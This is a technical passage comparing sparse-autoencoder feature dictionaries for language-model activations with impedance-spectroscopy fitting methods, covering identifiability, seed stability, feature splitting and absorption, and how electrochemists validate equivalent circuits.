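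As in the DRT fit, the penalty corresponds to a prior. Suppose the reconstruction errors are independent and Gaussian with variance σ², and the strengths follow an exponential distribution with mean s, whose density is proportional to exp(−z/s) for a strength z. For a given dictionary, the most probable strengths then minimise the expression above with λ = 2σ²/s. If σ is 0.1 and s is 2, for example, λ is 0.01.

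| | DRT fit | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Data | One impedance spectrum | Activations from a large body of text |
| Misfit | ‖Z − Aγ‖² | ‖h − Dz‖², averaged over activations |
| Building blocks | Resistor-capacitor pairs on a fixed grid of time constants | Directions learned from the data |
| Unknowns | γ | A list z for each activation, and D |
| Usual penalty | Size or roughness of γ | Sum of the strengths, or a cap on active features |
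| Analyst's main choices | λ and the type of penalty | λ or the cap, and the size of the dictionary |

A smoothness penalty would make no sense for an SAE, because its features have no natural order and therefore no neighbours.

The sum-of-strengths penalty sets weak features exactly to zero, but it also shrinks the others. With λ = 1, the activation (3, 4) gets a strength of 4.5 in the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of 5, because lowering the strength by λ/2 reduces the penalty by more than it increases the error. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes this tension as the motive for newer designs. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest strengths for each activation and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and penalises the number of active features instead of their total strength. These designs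 avoid the shrinkage, but a cap on the number of active features, such as k = 64, is still an assumption about the network.

### Learned building blocks

With a fixed dictionary, finding the strengths under the penalty is a bowl-shaped problem, like the DRT fit. Learning the dictionary too gives the problem several minima. Suppose the features (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct the data perfectly. Swapping them in the dictionary gives an equally good fit, but halfway between the two dictionaries, both features are (0.5, 0.5), which fits badly. The two good fits are therefore separate minima, which a bowl-shaped problem can't have.

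This ambiguity is harmless, like the order of the pairs in the series form, but other minima are worse. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two true features at right angles. One learned feature responds to both and reconstructs each as the point halfway between them, while the other learned feature is never active. As long as the first feature responds to both inputs, changing only the half of the SAE that computes strengths, or only the half that reconstructs, does not reduce the error. Training can get stuck there even though a perfect solution exists. They also prove that an SAE can have zero reconstruction error without recovering any true feature. Their proof concerns reconstruction error alone, so an added penalty could still rule out some false solutions.

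The DRT avoids these minima because time constants lie on a line, which a grid of a few hundred values can cover. No practical grid could cover the directions in the 768-dimensional space of GPT-2 small's activations. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that, for N activations, every local minimum is global if the dictionary has at least N(N + 1)/2 directions, or about 500,000 for a thousand activations. But one of the global minima then gives each activation its own feature, which merely lists the data.

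### Dictionaries trained from different seeds

A seed determines the random numbers from which training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired each feature of one SAE with a feature of another to maximize the average cosine of the angle between paired directions. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

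A feature counted as shared if its cosine with its partner was at least 0.7, both for the direction the SAE uses to detect the feature and for the direction it uses to rebuild the activation. The partner had to be the same in both cases. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so matched directions can still differ considerably, although they are far closer than chance in hundreds of dimensions.

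By this standard, two SAEs with about 33,000 features each, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42 percent of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30 percent. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M from different seeds, about 35 percent of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

Some of the unshared features are meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label was a good predictor of where it was active. Its partner in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of only 0.10, responded to one or a few characters inside longer words. Features shared by more seeds had more accurate labels on average, but someone who trained only one SAE would miss some interpretable features.

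The overlap fell when Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or allowed more active features, and it rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with the sum-of-strengths penalty than for TopK SAEs.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in more detail in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time. For each feature of one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a feature whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, about 75 percent did. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 percent of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5 percent. The table compares several types of SAE with the same dictionary size.

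| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-of-strengths penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| Sum-of-strengths penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

These SAEs look more reproducible than those of Paulo and Belrose, but the studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared only the directions used for reconstruction.

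At about 60 active features, the sum-of-strengths penalty gives a more stable dictionary but a worse reconstruction. The worse fit does not fully explain the stability, because a dictionary trained with this penalty and 91 active features explains almost as much variance as TopK with 32 and has far fewer unstable features. But a dictionary that reappears with every seed is not necessarily the one the network uses, because a strong penalty may determine features that the data leave undetermined.

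Comparing seeds therefore reveals only part of the ambiguity. When seeds disagree, the data and the objective together did not lead training to one answer. Restarting a DRT program gives the same answer each time, so an analyst has to change λ or the type of penalty to see the alternatives. When seeds agree, an SAE researcher would likewise have to change the type of SAE or the size of the dictionary.

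### Unstable features in reproducible subspaces

Two dictionaries can have different features and still describe the same part of the activation space. Suppose a concept varies evenly around a circle in some plane. Three directions in the plane, 120 degrees apart, can reconstruct every point on the circle with at most two active at a time. Rotating all three by the same angle gives different features that reconstruct the circle equally well, with the same average strength, so the data determine the plane but leave infinitely many choices of features.

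Gerasimov and colleagues tested a similar case with artificial activations in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the true features pointed in general directions, and another 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained with different random seeds recovered the 80 general features almost perfectly, but features from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the unstable features also occupy a smaller part of the space. Measured by effective rank, they fill 59 to 65 percent of the available dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for the stable ones. The main directions that the unstable features span in one run also account well for the unstable features of other runs. Any two subspaces that fill 60 percent of the dimensions overlap considerably by chance, so the agreement on the main directions is more informative than the overlap of the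 whole subspaces. Gerasimov and colleagues say that their results support this mechanism but don't prove that it accounts for every unstable feature.

A total can be reliable even when its division into parts is not, as with the two DRT solvers that produced different peaks but the same total resistance.

The unstable features also affect the model less. They are active at 0.18 percent of token positions on average, against 0.44 percent for stable features. To make up for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, but this still harmed the reconstruction and the model's predictions less. Labels mention word fragments more often for unstable features (39 percent against 11 percent) and phrases more often for stable features (32 percent against 4 percent). Longer training helped only up to a point, with about 8 percent of the features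 still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

### When the data determine the dictionary

Mathematicians have proved that some data do determine a dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, assume that every data point is an exact sum of at most k features. If each data point used only one feature, the data would lie on a set of lines through the origin, and those lines would be the dictionary. With two features at a time, the data lie on planes, and the features are the lines where planes meet. The general proof extends this idea to k features. It has two main conditions:

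- Two different lists of strengths, each with at most k active features, never produce the same data point. This is the spark condition.
- The data contain enough examples of every possible combination of k features.

Any dictionary that reconstructs such data with k features at a time must then be the original, apart from the order and scale of its directions. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) calls such a solution "essentially unique".

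The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) fail the spark condition for k = 2, because (3, 4) can be made either as 3(1, 0) + 4(0, 1) or as 5(0.6, 0.8). Twenty features in one plane fail it for the same reason. Almost every randomly chosen dictionary meets the condition when activations have at least 2k dimensions, but nobody has an efficient general method for checking whether a given dictionary does.

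The condition on the amount of data is much harder to meet. In one version of the theorem, k + 1 random examples of each combination of k active features are enough. With 10 features and 2 active at a time, there are 45 combinations, so 135 examples are enough. With 16,384 features and 64 active, the number of examples is about 10¹⁸². That many are sufficient but not necessary, and far fewer are enough under other assumptions. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* reports that earlier work with random sparse data needed only about r log r examples for r features, provided that at most about √r were active at once.

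Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, prove that uniqueness still holds when noise is small enough, with an error in the recovered directions at most proportional to the noise. They also show that choosing too large a dictionary can reduce the number of true features it is guaranteed to contain. In one arrangement with 100 true features, each belonging to just two groups of ten that occur together, a dictionary with 110 directions is guaranteed to contain at least 90 of the true features, but not all 100. Nobody knows the true number of features for a language model, or whether there is one.

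*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) adapts these results to SAEs. It calls an SAE nearly identifiable if independent training runs on unlimited data would give almost the same dictionary and almost the same feature strengths for each activation, apart from the order and sign of the features. The definition includes the strengths because they can differ even when the dictionary is stable, as the two ways to make (3, 4) show. Runs that all made the same mistake would still satisfy the definition, since it requires only that they agree.

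They prove that two SAEs must nearly agree under four conditions:

- Both reconstruct almost every activation with little error.
- Features that are active on the same activation, or on any two activations taken together, are close to perpendicular.
- Features occur in varied enough combinations that any one of them can be the only feature two activations share.
- Within each combination, the strengths vary freely.

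Nelson and colleagues then changed the standard TopK SAE by allowing negative strengths, adding a penalty that pushes features that are active together towards right angles, and using a more powerful method to compute the strengths. On artificial data with 4,096 random features, the average cosine between matched features from different seeds rose from 0.61 to 0.999, and the overlap between the sets of active features rose from 0.11 to 0.997. Part of this gain came from matching the prior to the data, because the artificial strengths could be negative and a standard TopK SAE allows only positive ones.

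Real activations from Pythia-160M gave a different result.

| Version | Reconstruction error | Cosine of matched features | Overlap of active sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.166 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.177 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| With the right-angle penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| With all three changes | 0.148 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On the real activations, the version with the lowest error was the least stable, although it had been almost perfectly stable on the artificial data. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation. They may be right, but the real activations may also violate the theorem's other conditions.

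### Whether activations meet these conditions

Nobody has shown that a language model's activations meet the conditions, and there are reasons to doubt that they do. The TopK SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues leave about 10 percent of the variance unexplained, so the model's activations are not exact sums of 64 features from those dictionaries. Dorrell considers it unclear whether networks represent information by adding features linearly at all.

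Some concepts probably do not correspond to single directions. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language models place the days of the week around a circle in a plane. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) contrasts two ways to describe such a curved set. A sparse autoencoder uses a group of directions whose combinations include every point in the set, while other methods place landmark points along it.

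Hindupur and colleagues also work out what each type of SAE assumes about how concepts are arranged. With the sum-of-strengths penalty or JumpReLU, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, which works if such a boundary can separate the feature's concept from all the others. A TopK SAE assumes that concepts lie in different directions from the origin and that each one needs the same number of dimensions.

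Experiments confirmed these limits. In a two-dimensional test, some clusters were so close to the origin that no flat boundary could separate them from clusters farther out. The SAEs with flat boundaries identified a distant cluster perfectly, but on a near one they scored no more than 0.5 out of 1 on a measure that counts both misses and false alarms. In another test, five clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and a TopK SAE explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

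Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE that measures distances to learned points, and it scored 1 on both the near and the distant cluster. But it assumes that distance separates the concepts, and they warn that it can divide a concept too finely. Choosing between these types of SAE is like choosing between a smoothness prior and a sparsity prior for a DRT, because the better choice depends on the structure the analyst is trying to find.

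Even when a linear model is correct, the type of SAE affects how many of the true features it recovers. Tang and colleagues generated activations from 1,000 known features, each active at most 1 percent of the time, and trained SAEs with 16,000 features on those activations. A TopK SAE recovered 85 percent of the true features with a cosine above 0.95. An SAE with the sum-of-strengths penalty recovered none, and its average best cosine was 0.21, slightly above the 0.15 or so expected from random directions. Such a low score may reflect poor settings as much as the penalty itself, but it is still a reason not to treat the stability of this type of SAE in GPT-2 as evidence that its features are true.

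### Dictionary size and compound features

Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries from 768 to 98,304 features. They then inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Some insertions improved the reconstruction, which means the smaller SAE lacked that information. For example, the SAE with 1,536 features had a feature for the phrase "make sure" that resembled nothing in the SAE with 768. Other insertions made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated information already there. These features could instead replace similar ones in the smaller SAE.

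Some of the replacements resembled several smaller features. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and would use two of them for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations and use one. If "blue" and "square" are perpendicular and each has strength 1, a single "blue square" feature has a strength of 1.41, while the separate features have a total strength of 2. A penalty on total strength and a cap on the number of active features therefore both favour the combination, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

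To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the feature directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE represented a feature for Albert Einstein as a sum of features for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. Given the parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55 percent of the variance in the directions, and they also had to choose its size and sparsity. The results are therefore good evidence that the first SAE's features are compound, but weaker evidence that the parts are basic.

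Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete list of basic features, and they recommend choosing the size to suit the task. In a DRT, adding time constants hardly changes the curve once the grid is fine enough, as long as the penalty is scaled to match. Enlarging a dictionary, however, keeps changing the features. Dorrell shows that features can keep splitting until there is one for every direction in which activations lie from a central point.

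### Splitting and absorption

In feature splitting, narrower features in a larger dictionary replace a broad feature from a smaller one. For example, a single feature for base64, a way to write computer data as text, split into features for letters, for digits and for encoded ordinary text. In feature absorption, a broad feature stays in the dictionary but fails to activate on some inputs where it should. A feature for words that start with S might not activate on "short" because a feature for "short" activates instead.

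The penalty can produce absorption even when the reconstruction is perfect. Suppose the network represents "starts with S" by (1, 0) and adds (0, 1) when the word is "short". The activation for "short" is then (1, 1), and the two true features rebuild it with a total strength of 2. A dictionary with (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) is the same size but has a lower penalty, because the second direction rebuilds "short" by itself with a strength of 1.41, while (1, 0) still rebuilds every other word that starts with S. The reconstruction stays perfect because "short" always starts with S, so the SAE never has to rebuild (0, 1) alone.

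Dorrell proves a general version for the sum-of-strengths penalty. In an optimal dictionary, no feature is active only when another feature is active, unless the two have the same direction. For example, "Labrador" and "dog" can't both be features in their ordinary senses, because every Labrador is a dog. So the absence of such a hierarchy in an SAE isn't evidence that the network lacks one.

A trained SAE for GPT-2 had no violations of this rule among about 14 million pairs of features on text like its training data. Violations appeared on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. Dorrell suggests using them as a sign that a dictionary no longer suits the data.

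Hierarchies also break the conditions for uniqueness. The theorem of Nelson and colleagues requires two activations that share only the feature "short". But if "short" is active only when "starts with S" is, any two activations that share "short" also share "starts with S". Many human concepts form hierarchies, so the conditions probably fail often.

### Comparison with false and merged peaks

Splitting resembles the way a single diffusion process produces a series of DRT peaks. The number of visible peaks depends on λ, and the number of base64 features depends on dictionary size, so neither number measures how many separate things are in the cell or the network.

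The resemblance to false peaks caused by noise is weaker. Better measurements remove those peaks, but unlimited text would not prevent splitting, because the objective favours it. A noise peak also corresponds to nothing in the cell, whereas digits in base64 are a real category of text, although it is uncertain whether the network treats them as a separate category.

A compound "blue square" feature is somewhat like two merged DRT peaks. The merged peak has about the combined resistance of the two processes, and the compound feature reconstructs the same activation as its parts would together. But peaks merge when their time constants are close, while features merge when they occur together, even if their directions are perpendicular. Less noise and a weaker penalty can separate the peaks, but more text of the same kind would not separate features that always occur together.

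Absorption has no close counterpart in a single DRT, which assigns each process one amount of resistance. Absorption is visible only across many activations, where a feature is sometimes inactive when it should be active. The nearest equivalent would be a peak that disappears from some spectra in a series because the fit assigns its resistance to a neighbouring peak. Researchers can easily miss these gaps if they label a feature from the passages where it is strongest. Someone who used the "starts with S" feature to find words beginning with S would miss "short", even though the label seemed right and the reconstruction was perfect.

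## How electrochemists test a circuit beyond its fit

Once a circuit fits, electrochemists can check whether the remaining errors show a pattern, and whether the data are sound and extend to low enough frequencies. These checks use only the impedance, which is the same for the series, ladder and parallel forms, so they can't distinguish the three. To do that, electrochemists need new data, which they can get by altering the cell, applying a stronger signal or adding an electrode.

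### Residuals

The residuals of a fit are the differences between the measured and the calculated impedance at each frequency. The circuit's formula is adequate if the residuals scatter at random and are about as large as the noise, but wrong if they follow a pattern. For example, the single resistor-capacitor pair that matches the three-circuit example at frequencies below 8 hertz is off by about 12 percent at 80 hertz.

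Residuals can rule out a circuit that is too simple, but they can't be used to choose among circuits that share the right formula. Harrington and van den Driessche compare this step to asking whether data fit a straight line or a quadratic, where it doesn't matter how one writes the equation of the line. Smaller residuals don't make a circuit more realistic either. Dierickx and colleagues, who replaced two elements of a fuel-cell circuit with a detailed electrode model, point out that a simpler circuit can always fit with smaller errors without being physically meaningful.

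### The Kramers-Kronig relations

The Kramers-Kronig relations test the data. They hold for any system that is linear (doubling the signal doubles the response), causal (the response never comes before the signal) and stable (the system does not drift, and it settles when the signal stops). In such a system, the two coordinates of the impedance plot are not independent. The values of y at all frequencies determine x at any frequency ω, apart from a constant:

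x(ω) = x(∞) + (2/π) ∫₀^∞ [u y(u) − ω y(ω)] / (u² − ω²) du.

For one resistor-capacitor pair, the fraction inside the integral simplifies to Rτ/[(1 + u²τ²)(1 + ω²τ²)]. Its integral over u is πR/[2(1 + ω²τ²)], and multiplying by 2/π gives R/(1 + ω²τ²), which is the correct x.

At zero frequency, the relation says that the width of the plot, x(0) − x(∞), equals 2/π times the area under y plotted against ln ω. Suppose an experimenter measures a resistor-capacitor pair of 100 ohms and 20 microfarads, sweeping from high to low frequencies, and the resistance jumps to 120 ohms when the sweep reaches 80 hertz. The plot then ends at 120 ohms, but the width calculated from the area is only 117 ohms. The mismatch shows that the cell changed during the measurement.

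Nobody can calculate the integral exactly from real data, because it needs a continuous curve from zero to infinite frequency and the measurements are noisy, separate points in a limited range (*Electrochemical impedance spectroscopy beyond linearity and stationarity*, 2023). Software therefore fits a very flexible circuit that obeys the relations by construction. A common choice is a resistor in series with about as many resistor-capacitor pairs as there are data points (*Basics of Electrochemical Impedance Spectroscopy*). If even this circuit fits badly, the data must violate one of the conditions, and there is little point in fitting another circuit to them. Another version of the test fits the circuit to the real parts alone and checks whether it predicts the imaginary parts.

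The test can also help plan a measurement. Mittal and colleagues note that experimenters can use it to check whether a signal is small enough for a linear response but large enough to stand out from the instrument's noise.

The Kramers-Kronig test can't show which circuit is correct, however, because every circuit of resistors, capacitors and inductors with positive values satisfies the relations, including the wrong ones. Harrington and van den Driessche therefore regard a successful fit to such a circuit as enough to validate the data.

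### The slope of the steady-state curve

Sound data may still be incomplete, because a slow process may respond only below the lowest measured frequency. To check for this, an experimenter can hold the cell at several steady voltages, wait for the current to settle at each, and divide the change in voltage by the change in current to get the polarisation resistance. Harrington and van den Driessche prove that in a stable system this resistance equals the impedance at zero frequency. They are equal because a very slow sine wave gives every process time to keep up, so the cell passes through a series of steady states.

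Suppose the cell in the three-circuit example had another pair in series, with a resistance of 60 ohms and a time constant of 100 seconds. An impedance measurement that stopped at 0.1 hertz would end near 200 ohms and show almost no sign of this pair. But raising the steady voltage by 2.6 millivolts would eventually raise the current by 10 microamperes, which gives a polarisation resistance of 260 ohms. The extra 60 ohms must come from a process below the measured frequency range. If the polarisation resistance were smaller than the resistance at the end of the plot, the missing process would be inductive. Harrington and van den Driessche consider this comparison the most useful test of whether a measurement reached low enough frequencies.

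Without the extra pair, the polarisation resistance is 200 ohms in all three forms, because they have the same total resistance. Small voltage steps and current pulses can't distinguish the forms either, because the impedance determines the response to any small signal at the same two terminals.

### Changing one part of the cell

Suppose the cell really consists of two pairs in series, and the experimenter does something that doubles the resistance of the second pair from 100 to 200 ohms. The impedance becomes

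Z = 100/(1 + 0.001s) + 200/(1 + 0.006s) = (300 + 0.8s) / [(1 + 0.001s)(1 + 0.006s)].

All three forms can still fit this impedance perfectly, with the following values.

| Form | Resistors before (ohms) | Resistors after (ohms) | Capacitors before (microfarads) | Capacitors after (microfarads) | Elements changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series | 100, 100 | 100, 200 | 10, 30 | 10, 30 | 1 |
| Ladder | 160, 40 | 168.4, 131.6 | 7.5, 62.5 | 7.5, 36.1 | 3 |
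| Parallel | 200, 800 | 300, 384 | 7.5, 2.5 | 7.5, 6.9 | 3 |

The series form can account for the change with one new value, while the other two forms need three each. If the experimenter has good reason to believe that only one part of the cell changed, the series form is the most plausible.

The test can also favour the ladder. If the cell were really a ladder and its 40-ohm resistor doubled, only that element of the ladder would change, but all four elements of the series form would. The series form's resistors would go from 100 ohms each to 116.6 and 123.4 ohms, and its capacitors from 10 and 30 microfarads to 8.9 and 46.7.

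Some changes distinguish only some of the forms. Doubling the 7.5-microfarad capacitor that the ladder and parallel forms share changes one element in each of them but all four in the series form. The series form would then have resistors of 40 and 160 ohms and capacitors of 37.5 and 25 microfarads. This result would count against the series form but would not help choose between the other two. Doubling the electrode's area would not distinguish any of the forms, because it halves every resistance and doubles every capacitance in all three.

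The argument assumes that the experimenter's change affects one physical part of the cell, and that this part corresponds to one element of the right circuit. The experimenter can't confirm this from the impedance, so support for it has to come from chemistry or other experiments. Warming a cell, for example, usually speeds up several processes at once. If all four elements of a series cell happened to shift to the values in the ladder example above, the ladder fit would show only one changed element and wrongly seem correct. This would be quite a coincidence, and it would have to happen again at every step if the experimenter changed the cell gradually. Errors in the fit matter too, because an analyst might take the ladder's first resistor as constant when it rises by only 5 percent in the table.

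Voltage is easy to change, but changing it often affects more than one element. In BioLogic's *ZSim and ZFit as learning tools. Part V*, the series and ladder forms both fitted the spectra of a test box from 0.4 to 0.6 volts. The two fits gave different resistances, but these changed with voltage in similar ways, and BioLogic found no reason in the data to prefer either form. It recommends using knowledge of the system to choose between them. For a single electrode measured against a reference, BioLogic chooses the ladder, because its outer capacitor can represent the double layer. For a complete battery or fuel cell, it chooses the series form, with one pair for each electrode.

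### Coatings and fuel cells

*Basics of Electrochemical Impedance Spectroscopy* suggests checking a model by altering one component of the cell, such as by changing the thickness of a paint layer. Its circuit for damaged paint on metal is a ladder, apart from the resistance of the solution. The outer 4-nanofarad capacitor represents the paint, and a 3,400-ohm resistor represents liquid-filled pores. A 2,500-ohm resistor and a 4-microfarad capacitor together represent the exposed metal underneath.

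Gamry's *EIS of Organic Coatings and Paints* notes that a coating's capacitance falls as its thickness rises. Doubling the paint's thickness should therefore lower its capacitance to 2 nanofarads. The pores would also be twice as long, so their resistance should rise to 6,800 ohms, while the pair for the metal should stay the same. The analyst can thus predict, before measuring, which two elements will change and by how much. In the parallel form, all four elements would have to change, and the resistor across the terminals would rise from 5,900 to 9,300 ohms.

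The series form would pass this test almost as well as the ladder, because the two forms have nearly equal values when the time constants are far apart. Here they differ by a factor of more than 700. Fitting the series form to the original coating gives resistances of 3,393 and 2,507 ohms, within 0.3 percent of the ladder's, so the choice between them has little effect on what the analyst would conclude about the paint. The physical interpretation is open to more serious doubt, because researchers disagree about which processes the circuit's elements represent, and a thicker layer of paint might also have fewer pores.

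Dierickx and colleagues use the same approach on solid oxide fuel cells, which have a ceramic electrolyte that conducts oxygen ions. They change one operating condition at a time and record how each part of the impedance responds. Their list of processes shows why this works.

| Process | Oxygen at the cathode | Hydrogen and steam at the anode | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas diffusion in the cathode | Yes | No | Weakly |
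| Oxygen exchange and diffusion in the cathode material | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ion transport in the electrolyte | No | No | Yes |
| Gas diffusion in the anode | No | Yes | Weakly |
| Reaction and ion transport in the anode | No | Yes | Yes |

Each process responds to a different combination of the three conditions, though no single condition isolates one process. Covering every combination of six settings for each of four operating conditions would require 1,296 spectra, but Dierickx and colleagues needed only about 100 for their first circuit. The same experiments help them recognise false peaks in a distribution of relaxation times, because false peaks vary at random from one condition to the next while real ones change in a physically sensible way.

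In one of their examples, a slow process appeared when the fuel contained carbon monoxide. Adding 0.5 parts per million of hydrogen sulphide, which poisons the nickel in the anode, reduced this process's contribution to the impedance even though the total impedance grew. Their explanation is that the slow process involves a reaction of carbon monoxide with steam on the nickel surface, which the sulphur suppresses. The poison was not perfectly selective, since it also affected other processes in the anode. But because the slow process's contribution fell while the total rose, the result is still good evidence that this process is distinct from the others.

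Selective changes are harder to make in fuel cells with polymer membranes, because almost any change in the operating conditions also affects the humidity, and with it the electrodes and the membrane. Dierickx and colleagues describe how researchers instead measured the anode's contribution separately, in a symmetrical cell, and subtracted it from the impedance of the complete cell to get the cathode's contribution.

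Some parameters need a different kind of measurement. Faster reactions and better ion conduction have nearly the same effect on the impedance of a solid oxide anode, so Dierickx and colleagues took the electrode's internal structure from electron microscope images and measured the reaction on specially patterned electrodes, instead of fitting every value.

### From circuit elements to reaction steps

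To find the steps of a reaction on a metal surface, Harrington and van den Driessche recommend starting with properties that all equivalent forms of the circuit share, so the analyst can put off choosing between them. This strategy applies when dissolved molecules reach the surface quickly.

Electrochemists first count the elements of any circuit that fits, leaving out the solution resistance. The number of resistors equals the number of independent reaction steps, those that are not combinations of other steps. The total number of capacitors and inductors equals the number of resistors if the circuit conducts a steady current, and is one greater if the circuit blocks it.

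The analyst then uses the counts to screen possible mechanisms. A circuit that has two resistors and two capacitors and conducts a steady current, as in the three-circuit example, requires a mechanism with two independent steps. Only one step should remain independent when the electrons and dissolved species are left out of the equations. The oxidation of hydrogen on platinum passes this test. In the first step, a hydrogen molecule releases a proton and an electron and leaves one hydrogen atom on the surface. In the second, that atom gives up its electron and leaves as a proton. Without the electrons and dissolved species, the second step is the reverse of the first. A single-step reaction fails because its circuit would have only one resistor.

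Inductors also help identify the mechanism. Harrington and van den Driessche report in *Equivalent Circuits for Electrochemical Surface Reactions* that inductors can't arise at equilibrium or in a one-step mechanism. If only one kind of molecule or atom attaches to the surface, an inductor implies that one step releases an electron as the species attaches and another releases one as it leaves. The hydrogen mechanism has this structure.

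Several mechanisms usually remain after the screening. To choose between them, Harrington and van den Driessche fit the ladder form over a wide range of voltages and compare the changes in its elements with those each mechanism predicts. They start with the elements nearest the double-layer capacitor, which depend on the fewest rate constants. They consider this more systematic than fitting one proposed mechanism after another directly to the data.

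Some natural interpretations of a circuit can still be wrong. For example, a reaction can continue even when its circuit blocks steady current. In one such case, a molecule releases an electron as it attaches to the surface, rearranges, and takes up an electron as it leaves. The reaction continues at a steady rate, but the two electron transfers cancel, so no net current flows.

They also warn against the common practice of making a Tafel plot with the reciprocal of the charge-transfer resistance in place of the current. A standard Tafel plot shows voltage against the logarithm of the steady current, and electrochemists often use it to look for the slowest step in a reaction. The slope gives a number called the transfer coefficient. A value near 0.5 suggests that the first electron transfer is the slowest step, and other values suggest later steps.

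Harrington and van den Driessche calculated both plots for the hydrogen reaction, with the second step as the slow one. The steady current gave a transfer coefficient of 1.5, as theory predicts. The charge-transfer resistance gave 0.5, which would wrongly suggest that the first step was slow. This resistance describes the response at frequencies too high for the number of atoms on the surface to change. Both electron transfers therefore respond at once, whichever one limits the overall reaction. The resistance plot is reliable when the impedance has only one semicircle, and it can also reveal a step that transfers two electrons together. Otherwise, the voltage dependence of this resistance is weak evidence of which step is slow, even if the circuit and the fitted value are correct.

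### Measuring at several states of charge

An experimenter can change a battery's state of charge. *Physics-based battery model parametrisation from impedance data* (Hallemans, Courtier and colleagues, 2024) replaces the equivalent circuit with a physical model of both electrodes and the liquid between them. It fits the model's 18 unknown parameters to nine spectra at once, measured at charge levels from 10 to 90 percent.

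Fitting the spectra together helps to show which electrode each process belongs to. In the model, an electrode's charge-transfer resistance depends on how full of lithium the electrode is, and the two electrodes fill to different degrees. With the parameters Hallemans and colleagues used in their simulations, lowering the charge from 50 to 10 percent raises this resistance by about 57 percent in the negative electrode and 23 percent in the positive one, a difference that does not appear in a single spectrum.

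On simulated data, the fit assigned the parameters to the correct electrodes and recovered the diffusion times in both to within about 2 percent. It was much less accurate for parameters that hardly affect the impedance. The true relative porosity of the positive electrode was 0.71, but the best fit put it at 0.50, the lowest value the program allowed. Ten runs gave nearly the same wrong value, with a spread of only 0.002 percent. The average error of the fitted impedance was below 1 percent at every state of charge, so it did not reveal the problem.

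### Stronger signals

A signal somewhat stronger than usual reveals how the cell departs from linearity. For a simple reaction, the current is

i = i₀[exp((1 − β)v) − exp(−βv)] ≈ i₀[v + (1 − 2β)v²/2].

Here v is the voltage away from equilibrium in units of about 26 millivolts, i₀ sets the overall speed of the reaction, and β, between 0 and 1, describes how the effect of the voltage is split between the forward and backward reactions. The linear term does not contain β, so ordinary impedance measurements at equilibrium cannot determine it. But if v is a sine wave, the v² term adds a wave at twice the frequency, called the second harmonic, whose size depends on β. With β = 0.4 and an amplitude of 5 millivolts, the second harmonic is about 1 percent of the main current.

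In a complete battery, swapping the two electrodes' reaction resistances and capacitances leaves the fit to ordinary impedance data unchanged. When Kirk, Lewis-Douglas and colleagues fitted such data from a real cell, they therefore had to assume that the larger resistance belonged to the positive electrode. Their 2022 paper, *Nonlinear electrochemical impedance spectroscopy for lithium-ion battery model parameterization*, shows that the second harmonic removes this ambiguity in most cases and also determines β for each electrode.

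The harmonic also revealed a possible fault in their model. The model fitted both sets of data very well, but the diffusion times that suited the ordinary impedance were far from those that suited the second harmonic. This conflict did not appear in simulations where the model was correct by construction. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the model may describe diffusion wrongly or leave out something important, such as the movement of lithium through the liquid.

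Kirk and colleagues then predicted the cell's voltage during an electric-vehicle driving cycle. The typical error was 15.2 millivolts with parameters from ordinary impedance and 11.1 millivolts with parameters that also used the harmonic. Both predictions are good, yet the two estimates of the diffusion time in the negative electrode differed by a factor of ten. The team warns that predictions of the battery's internal state may therefore differ greatly, which matters for predicting how it will age.

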